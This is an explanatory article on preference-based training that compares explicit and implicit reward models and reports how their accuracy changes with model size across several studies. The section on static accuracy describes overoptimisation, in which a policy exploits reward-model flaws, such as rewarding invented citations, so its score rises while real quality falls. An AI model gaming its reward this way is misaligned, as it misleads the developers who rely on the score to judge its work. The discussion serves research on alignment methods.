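# How reward models change with model size in preference-based training

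## Explicit and implicit reward models

Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text in very large collections of documents. This training lets them continue almost any text, but it does not favour helpful answers over unhelpful ones. Developers therefore train them further, usually on example answers written by people and then on comparisons. A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person or another model preferred. Training on comparisons is called preference-based training, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

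Preference-based training uses comparisons between answers to learn a reward, a number for how good an answer is. In classic RLHF, a separate network called the reward model produces that number. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, has no separate reward model and instead derives the reward from the probabilities that the language model being trained gives to answers. In both methods the reward comes from a neural network, and a network with more parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) takes more compute to train and run. Developers want to know how much more accurate the reward becomes with size, whether the ranking of methods stays the same as models grow, and whether the measurements they track during training remain informative.

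### One comparison and the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose a prompt $x$ asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a six-year-old could understand. One answer describes sunlight bouncing around in the air, and the other gives the formula for Rayleigh scattering. A labeller prefers the first answer, so the first is $y_w$ (the winner) and the second is $y_l$ (the loser).

The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

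$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

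$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the comparisons. A model that puts the plain answer 3 points ahead pays a loss of about 0.05 on this pair. If it puts the formula 3 points ahead, it pays about 3.05.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a raw score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. DPO depends on the loss being unaffected by such shifts.

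### The explicit reward model and what follows it

An explicit reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. The last layer normally converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A reward model instead has a linear head, which computes a single score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the last token of the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the default design and adds that developers most often train for only one pass through the data, because more passes lead to overfitting. Almost all the parameters are in the layers before the head, so a "6B reward model" is a language model of 6 billion parameters that outputs a score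 instead of text.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking served as a comparison. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

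With the scores in hand, the developers train the language model itself, which in this setting has the name policy. They look for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL divergence measures the drift: sample answers from the policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference model, and average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.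 InstructGPT's developers maximised the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples answers, scores them, and moves the policy in small steps towards the ones that scored well.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy's parameters. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared it with reinforcement learning to see whether the two methods fail differently. They computed its KL divergence from the starting policy as $\mathrm{KL}=\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 draws and only about 10 for 60,000. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the starting policy with probability $n/(n+1)$,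 as ranked by the same reward, and that no other policy with the same KL divergence improves on this win rate by as much as one percentage point.

However, the formula can overestimate the drift. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a counterexample in which the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. This happens, for instance, when a policy has only two equally likely answers. The problem is probably small for long free-form answers, but it matters for prompts with few plausible replies.

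### Deriving DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to optimise the same penalised objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

**The best policy for a given reward.** Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

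$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values don't sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and adds only a term, $-\log Z(x)$, that the policy cannot influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

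$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This formula shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-reward answers, more strongly when $\beta$ is small. Using it directly is infeasible because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer.

**The reward in terms of that policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

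The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$ term, so it cancels.

**The loss.** What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

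This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score. That score is the implicit reward.

Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that training has raised the log-probability of the plain answer about the sky from −42 to −40 and lowered that of the formula from −44 to −45. The implicit rewards are $0.1\times 2=0.2$ and $0.1\times(-1)=-0.1$. The margin between them is 0.3, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the plain answer is $\sigma(0.3)\approx 0.57$, and the loss is about 0.55. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was $\log 2\approx 0.69$. An explicit reward model that scored the answers 1.3 and 1.0 would also have a loss of 0.55. When $\beta$ is small, modest implicit rewards correspond to large changes in the policy's behaviour. Here, the odds of its writing the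 plain answer over the formula have risen about twentyfold, from 7 to 1 to nearly 150 to 1, although the predicted preference is only 57%.

The same loss can also result when both answers become less likely. If the plain answer had fallen to −43 and the formula to −48, the implicit rewards would be −0.1 and −0.4, and the margin would again be 0.3. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert warns that the loss can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the margin. The lost probability goes to other texts, and the comparison provides no information about them.

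Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, for any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, some policy implicitly expresses an equivalent one. The proof allows the policy to be any distribution, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can't represent every distribution, which is one reason to expect size to matter.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an explicit and an implicit reward model can share the starting language model, the comparisons and the loss, and differ only in whether the score comes from a linear head or from the probability of the answer. In practice, training with them differs more. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once for classic RLHF (the policy, the reference model, the reward model,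 and a value model that estimates the future score) and two for DPO. Standard DPO is also offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, while PPO is online and trains on fresh answers from the current policy.

### SimPO

Many variants of DPO change how the implicit reward depends on probability. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model and divided by the length of the answer, $|y|$ tokens, so that the reward is the average log-probability per token times a constant. They also required the winner to lead by a target margin $\gamma$:

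$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

SimPO recommends a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. It has no KL penalty and relies on a low learning rate and varied data to limit drift. It was motivated by a mismatch in DPO, where the reward depends on a reference model but the trained model generates text from its own probabilities alone. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. In the example above, suppose the plain answer has 40 tokens and the formula has 50. Their average log-probabilities after training are then −1.0 and −0.9, so SimPO's reward ranks the formula higher, although DPO's reward orders the pair correctly. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the SimPO loss is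 about 1.10. Without the division by length, the trained models tended towards longer and worse answers.

### Generative reward models

An explicit reward model can also keep its ability to write and give its verdict as text. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked a model whether a solution was correct and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the model writes out its reasoning first, and the score can be averaged over several attempts (32 in most of their experiments), so a developer can improve accuracy with more computation as well as more parameters. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) applies the idea to comparisons by having the model read two answers and name the better one, with or without reasoning first. Such a model fits into the usual training loop. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a reasoning model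 supplies the reward in the KL-penalised objective given earlier, and it can judge answers singly, in pairs or in longer lists.

### Three sizes

"Larger models do better" is ambiguous because an experiment with an explicit reward model involves at least three networks whose sizes can vary: the reward model, which supplies the training signal; the policy, which learns from it; and a judge, which evaluates the policy's answers. The judge has no part in training, but its errors affect the reported result. It is either a strong commercial model or a "gold" reward model that stands for the true goal and also labelled the training comparisons, though human labellers sometimes take its place. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the reward model and the policy separately while using a fixed gold reward model as the judge.

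| Work | Reward model | Policy | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 6B | up to 175B | human labellers |
| Gao and colleagues | 3M to 3B | 1.2B and 6B | 6B gold reward model |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 14B | 0.6B to 8B | 32B gold reward model |
| Meng and colleagues | same network as the policy | 7B to 9B | GPT-4 models |

InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy because a small model saved computation and training a 175B reward model could be unstable. Gold reward models have grown since Gao's experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with a gold model of 70 billion.

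In DPO and SimPO the reward model and the policy are one network, so their sizes cannot differ. A developer who moves from a 1B to an 8B model gets a larger reward model and a larger policy together, and in DPO a larger reference model as well. If the 8B model gives better answers, the developer can't tell whether it extracted a better reward from the comparisons or simply wrote better to begin with. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, note that the quality of the implicit reward depends on the generative power of the underlying language model. They also found it somewhat less accurate than an explicit reward on unfamiliar data. Because DPO-type methods have no separate learned reward to track, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures them by how often GPT-4, a separate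 judge, prefers the policy's answers.

With online DPO, the reward model and the policy can again differ in size. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, a separate generative reward model picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that choice. The reward model may then be several times larger than the policy. The policy still has an implicit reward, but now learns it from the separate model's choices.

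### Accuracy on fixed pairs and the quality of the policy

The easiest test of a reward model to run is static accuracy, the share of held-out answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Perfect accuracy isn't achievable when the labels come from people, because people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted their choices about 72% of the time.

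A developer ultimately wants a good policy, which static accuracy measures only indirectly. Static accuracy is measured on answers collected earlier, whereas the policy produces new ones that change during training. It also counts every misordered pair equally, while optimisation favours the answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model's only flaw is that it gives top marks to answers that cite an invented source, as 3% of the policy's answers do. Even if it misorders every pair in which exactly one answer cites an invented source, its accuracy on random pairs is still 94%. Yet in best-of-64 sampling, at least one of the 64 answers will cite an invented source 86% of the time, and the reward model will select one that does. Reinforcement learning exploits such flaws through many small updates, and past some point the learned score keeps rising while real quality falls,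 which researchers call overoptimisation. Static accuracy can even rank reward models in the wrong order, as Raychev and colleagues found when their more accurate judges often trained the weaker policies.

An implicit reward model and its policy are the same network, but that network can rank answers well and still fail to generate good ones. Razin and colleagues trained a 1B model on pairs of routes through a graph, where the preferred route was a Hamiltonian cycle (one that visits every point once and returns to its start). The model ranked 99% of held-out pairs correctly as an implicit reward model but generated no valid cycles as a policy. This can happen because the implicit reward measures how far an answer's probability has moved from the reference model's, and an answer can become thousands of times more likely while remaining too rare to appear.

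## Accuracy of explicit reward models at different sizes

The effect of size is easy to isolate with an explicit reward model. A researcher keeps the comparisons fixed, puts a larger language model under the same linear head, and measures static accuracy again. In *WorldPM*, the widest experiment of this kind, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same 15 million comparisons, drawn from votes on internet forums.

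According to Wang and colleagues, Amanda Askell and colleagues had already trained reward models on forum votes in 2021. Askell's team found that this first round of training helped the models learn more from a small set of human comparisons. But they had only about 5,000 human samples, and their test pairs came from the same source as their training pairs, so their work left open how accuracy on unfamiliar pairs changes with scale.

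### Forum votes at 1.5B, 7B and 72B

The 15 million comparisons come from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. For each question, Wang and colleagues drew two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as the winner. They chose StackExchange after trial runs in which 7B reward models trained on its votes were more accurate than those trained on votes from Reddit or Quora.

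They then tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets as the training data grew. In the adversarial tests, the worse answer contains a deliberate factual error, or reads well but is off-topic or incomplete. The objective tests pair a correct answer with a wrong one in subjects such as coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The subjective tests record which answer a judge liked better. The judges were users of Chatbot Arena (a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers), the trained annotators behind the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4.

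| Tests | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | loss falls with more data | loss falls | loss falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | no improvement on any set | weak fall on two sets, rise on some of the harder ones | loss falls on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | no fall | no fall | no fall, and little difference from 7B |

The adversarial losses fell as a power law in the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by the same percentage. Three model sizes would be too few to establish such a law for parameter count.

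A rising loss also need not mean falling accuracy. The Bradley–Terry loss is heavy for confident errors, so a model whose score gaps widen can have a higher loss while it orders just as many pairs correctly. Accuracies are available from a second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues trained 7B and 72B reward models on three public sets of ordinary comparisons, with and without the forum stage first. The runs without the forum stage show what size does for a conventional reward model. Averaging the published accuracies within each group gives these gains from 7B to 72B, in percentage points:

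| Training comparisons | Subjective | Objective | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | +1.5 | +4.3 | +15.0 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | +0.3 | +5.7 | +13.1 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | +0.9 | +6.4 | +12.6 |

The three groups rank in the same order here, although the training data are entirely different. With the largest training set, accuracy at spotting inserted factual errors rose from 57% to 77%, while accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes rose from 65.5% to 67.6%.

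Much of the adversarial gain from size arises because style affects larger models' scores less. When Wang and colleagues corrected the scores for length and formatting, the average gain shrank to about 4 points, because the correction helped the 7B models far more than the 72B models. A 7B model can apparently detect wrong answers better than its raw scores suggest, but length and good formatting outweigh correctness in those scores.

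### Why the subjective results stayed flat

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains this result too. Their models initially relied on length more than the forum voters did, but this reliance decreased as data and model size grew. Early in training, accuracy on held-out forum pairs was 82% when the longer answer won and 57% when the shorter one did. The first figure then stayed about level while the second rose. If Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 favour long, formatted answers, a reward model that stops favouring them will become less accurate on pairs judged by those users or GPT-4, even while it improves in other respects.

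To check this, for each test set they fitted a formula that adds weighted differences in length, lists, headers and bold text to the reward gap. After this adjustment for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the subjective tests, except on GPT-4's verdicts, where it did slightly worse. They also had both models pick the best of 256 answers. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, the 72B model's picks were clearly better. On AlpacaEval, whose instructions don't mention conciseness, its picks were better only after a correction for length.

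This is decent evidence that style hid part of the benefit of size, though the hidden part seems small. In the runs on ordinary comparisons, the same correction increases the average subjective gain from 7B to 72B, but the gain is still only between 1 and 2 points. Style also doesn't explain why more forum data didn't help. The loss stayed flat after the correction, and on HelpSteer2 the correction made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues leave this question open, but they suspect that forum voters and the judges also disagree about other things. They could not test this because they controlled only for length and formatting.

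### Reward-model families below 8B

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested more of the smaller sizes in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained seven reward models of 0.6B to 8B parameters on the same 26 million curated comparisons, and an eighth on a larger set. The models were built from two families of language models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. One of their benchmarks was RewardBench 2 (2025), in which the reward model has to pick the best of several answers, so random guessing scores well below 50%.

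In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to test reward models trained without human judgements. They cut web texts about mathematics into passages, split each passage in two, and trained the models to score each first half's true continuation above continuations from other passages. Each model trained on only 11 million tokens.

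| RewardBench 2 score | 0.6B | 1B to 1.7B | 3B to 4B | 7B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated comparisons, Qwen3 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 |
| Curated comparisons, Llama 3 | – | 64.3 | 74.7 | 84.1 |
| Web text only, Qwen2.5 | – | – | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Web text only, Llama 3 | – | 33.2 | 36.2 | – |

Larger models score higher within each family, but the gain depends heavily on the family. Qwen3 gained 2.7 points from 4B to 8B, while Llama gained 9.4 from 3B to 8B. At 8B, the two families are 5.9 points apart after training on identical comparisons, more than twice Qwen3's gain from 4B to 8B. The gap is even wider in the web-text experiment, where the 3B Qwen model beats the 3B Llama model by 10 points and tripling the Llama model's size adds only 3. Part of that gap may come from earlier training, because Fan and colleagues started with Qwen models that had already been trained to follow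 instructions and Llama models that had not.

Size also helped some skills much more than others. From 0.6B to 8B, the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' Qwen3 models rose from 58% to 80% on factual questions but only from 72% to 77% on mathematics. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, accuracy on the easy pairs was between 90% and 93% at all four sizes. On the hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer, it rose from 55% to 70%, which fits the adversarial results at larger sizes. Scores on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, did not rise steadily with size, and were 67.6, 72.9, 69.5 and 73.4 from the smallest model to the largest.

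Accuracy also rose with model size on a benchmark section built from human votes in Chatbot Arena, from 65.3% to 70.6% for the Qwen3 models and from 66.6% to 77.3% for the Llama models. Larger models can therefore get better at predicting what chat users like when trained on suitable comparisons. Wang and colleagues took their Chatbot Arena test from the same benchmark and saw no improvement with more forum data, so their result probably reflects a mismatch between forum votes and chat votes.

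With better data, a small reward model can also match a much larger one. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 1.7B model scored 75.2, against 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70B parameters. The 70B model still scored higher on RewardBench 2, with 76.5 against 68.3. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated comparisons to an early version of their training set, the result was no better than the model they had started with. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which extends the web-text method to images, similarly concludes that the choice of pairs determines which reward a model learns.

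### Diminishing returns

Accuracy gains often shrink toward the largest models in a series. *CodeScaler* (2026), a family of reward models for computer code, scored 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 on RM-Bench at 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. But when the models picked the best of eight programs, the gains grew with size. The benchmark average rose by 1.7 points from 1.7B to 4B and by 4.3 points from 4B to 8B.

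The most explicit claim of diminishing returns comes from *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). *SoliReward* trained reward models with 1B, 8B and 14B parameters to judge generated videos on physical realism (including whether bodies and objects were deformed) and fit to the prompt. It tested them on videos similar to the training data and on videos from generators outside that data.

| Accuracy (%) | 1B | 8B | 14B |
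|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, familiar videos | 76.25 | 78.48 | 78.57 |
| Realism, new generators | 77.65 | 81.43 | 81.71 |
| Fit to prompt, familiar videos | 77.48 | 79.02 | 78.83 |
| Fit to prompt, new generators | 58.45 | 63.46 | 65.29 |

Lian and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of scaling is reached by 8B. They suggest that the 8B model already has enough capacity for the task and that the 14B model would need more data, but they tested neither idea. They also point out that on new generators the average score gap between good and bad videos narrowed from 8B to 14B, which may be a sign of overfitting.

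The model sizes in the table are unevenly spaced, however. Going from 1B to 8B takes three doublings, and going from 8B to 14B takes about 0.8 of one. Per doubling, the gains in accuracy on realism shrink sharply after 8B, but the gains on fit to the prompt with new generators rise from about 1.7 points to about 2.3. Even this may be noise, because in their main comparison, Lian and colleagues report 80.08% and 60.25% on the new generators for what appears to be the same 8B model, instead of 81.43% and 63.46%. Those discrepancies are larger than the corresponding gains from 8B to 14B.

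### Label noise and other limits of the evidence

Wrong labels in a test set put a ceiling on measurable accuracy. Suppose every pair has one truly better answer, a fraction $q$ of the labels are right, and the reward model's errors are unrelated to the labellers' errors. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$m = aq+(1-a)(1-q)=(1-q)+(2q-1)\,a$$

If each test label is correct with probability $q$, a perfect model scores $q$, and any gain in true accuracy is multiplied by $2q-1$ in the measured score. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors were independent, $q^2+(1-q)^2=0.73$ and $q$ is about 0.84. A perfect model would then score about 84%, well above the agreement rate, and an improvement in true accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise measured accuracy from about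 70% to 77%.

Noise of this kind makes subjective tests less sensitive to size than objective ones, where a known solution usually determines which answer is right. But it would only reduce a gain of 6 points to about 4, which is still more than the 7B and 72B models showed. Those models also had room to improve. They scored between 61% and 68% on Chatbot Arena votes, and the 8B Llama model of Liu and colleagues later reached 77%, although some of those votes may have been in its training data.

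Video labels are even noisier. When five annotators compared pairs of videos for Lian and colleagues, they agreed only 55% of the time, though they seem to have had a third option besides the two videos, which lowers agreement. When they judged one video at a time as pass or fail, they agreed 77% of the time. The researchers therefore collected pass/fail judgments and made their training comparisons by pairing videos that passed with videos that failed.

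A reward model can also score well on a benchmark for the wrong reason. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that in video preference benchmarks, knowing which two generators made the videos is enough to predict 74% to 78% of the labels. A larger model could gain accuracy on such a benchmark just by getting better at recognising generators. Text benchmarks have similar flaws. In one coding test, Wang and colleagues found that the shorter of two answers by Claude 3 Haiku was usually correct, so they removed that model's answers.

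Older benchmarks now leave little room for improvement. On the chat section of the original RewardBench, 7B and 72B reward models both score around 98%. The 4B and 8B Qwen3 models differ by 0.3 points on the full benchmark and by 2.7 points on its successor. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably accompany better scores elsewhere.

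Finally, models of different sizes differ in more than parameter count, even within a family. The Llama series in the table above combines 1B and 3B models from one release with an 8B model from another. Training settings can also suit some sizes better than others. Wang and colleagues used a single learning rate for all three sizes after comparing several rates only at 7B, so that rate may have been less suitable for the 1.5B and 72B models.

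## Implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same data

When an explicit and an implicit reward model start from the same language model and are trained on the same comparisons with the same loss, any difference in their static accuracy comes mainly from how each computes its reward.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons

Lin and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2024 with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, all of which already followed instructions. From each model they trained both kinds of reward model on three datasets, one at a time. Two of these contain human choices (votes from Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with Claude). In the third, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 did the choosing. They then tested every reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, which included summaries of Reddit posts and answers based on web searches.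 These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the three training sets:

| Starting model | Familiar data, explicit | Familiar data, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on familiar data, which is close to chance, and over 90% on the other datasets. Across all of Lin's tests with shifted data, the implicit model was less accurate by 3 points on average and by 7 points in the worst case.

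The 90% figure seems to count averages over the five unfamiliar datasets, since results on individual datasets are more mixed. With Gemma 2B, the explicit model did better in 11 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set. The implicit model did slightly better when trained on Chatbot Arena and tested on another collection of chat answers, and clearly worse when trained on HH-RLHF and tested on chat.

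Datasets differ in both their prompts and their answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed just one of these at a time, using Gemma 2B. In one test, the reward models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 8B wrote the answers. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests.

They then tested whether the difference affects the trained policy. They gave Gemma 2B ordinary DPO training on UltraFeedback, followed by two rounds of iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that pairs the answers a reward model ranks best and worst out of eight. One run used an explicit reward model and the other used the implicit reward of the DPO policy, both learned from the same original comparisons. Ordinary DPO raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.88% to 10.09%.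 The extra rounds raised it to 13.86% with the explicit reward and 11.13% with the implicit one. This is a single comparison on the smallest of the three models, where the accuracy gap was also the widest.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To find out which kinds of shift cause the trouble, Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 at 1B, 3B and 8B, Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 3B, and Gemma 2 at 2B. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons until the models ordered over 99% of the training pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the answers in the test pairs in English, with as little overlap in wording as possible, and translated them into French and Spanish. The meaning stayed the same, so the better answer should have too. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found 39 faithful.

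Mathematics and code served as new subjects. In a second experiment the researchers reversed the roles and trained on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions. Accuracies in percent, averaged over the six models and three random seeds:

| Test pairs | Chat training, explicit | Chat training, implicit | Maths training, explicit | Maths training, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
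| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit model was better on all four versions of UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models handle new wording less well. The chat results alone support this only weakly, since paraphrasing lowered both models' scores by between 6 and 7 points and translation lowered the explicit model's score more. The explicit model was already ahead on the original test answers. The researchers attribute this to those answers being new wordings of content similar to that in the training answers.

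The maths results are more convincing. Both kinds of reward model learned RewardMATH almost perfectly. They were then tested on the maths pairs from RewardBench, which the study treats as the same subject in different wording. The explicit model scored 98.8%, while the implicit model did no better than guessing.

When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit model often did better than the explicit one. After chat training it was 22 points ahead on RewardBench mathematics and nearly 8 ahead on code, and after mathematics training it was almost 14 ahead on code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. The implicit model was much better at RewardBench mathematics after training on chat than after training on mathematics, which suggests that mathematics training had taught it the particular wording of RewardMATH solutions.

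On familiar pairs, the gap between implicit and explicit reward models was less than 3 points for Lin's models trained on UltraFeedback, but more than 10 for Razin's. Lin's team used far more comparisons, made one or two passes through them, and tuned each kind of reward model separately. Razin's team used the same learning rate for both kinds, but varying it and $\beta$ on the 8B Llama model didn't change the pattern, so the amount of data is the more likely cause. A reward model that learns about particular tokens would need to be trained on more of them, although neither team tested this directly.

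### How a training step spreads to other answers

Razin and colleagues explain the dependence on wording by deriving how one training step changes the reward of an answer outside the training data. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with some statement, and the training pair has "yes" as the winner and "no" as the loser. "Certainly" and "nope" are paraphrases of these answers that never occur in training. Razin and colleagues simplify the algebra by holding the hidden states fixed, so that training changes only the last layer.

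An explicit reward is the inner product of the linear head with the hidden state $h$ of the complete answer. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the reward of a new answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta r(x',y')=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

where $g=\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the model has the training pair in the wrong order. The inner product is larger when two hidden states are more alike. Language models tend to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, so suppose that the hidden state of "certainly" has an inner product of 0.9 with that of "yes" and 0.3 with that of "no". Its reward then rises by $0.6\,\eta g$. For "nope" the two values are the other way round, and its reward falls by the same amount. The model has learned to rank two answers that it never saw.

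The implicit reward depends on token probabilities. The last layer of a language model holds a separate row of numbers for each token, and multiplying that row by the hidden state gives the token's logit, the raw score used to compute its probability. The training step raises the logit of "yes" and lowers that of "no". It doesn't change the rows for "certainly" and "nope", but their probabilities change because all the probabilities must sum to 1.

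Suppose the model starts with 50% on "yes", 20% on "no", 20% on "certainly" and 10% on "nope", and that the step raises the logit of "yes" by a small amount $s$ and lowers that of "no" by the same amount. The log-probability of "yes" rises by $0.7s$, that of "no" falls by $1.3s$, and those of "certainly" and "nope" both fall by $0.3s$. Training on a pair that prefers "yes" to "no" has therefore made "certainly" less likely, even though it also expresses agreement. The implicit reward also still doesn't distinguish "certainly" from "nope", since both changed by the same amount.

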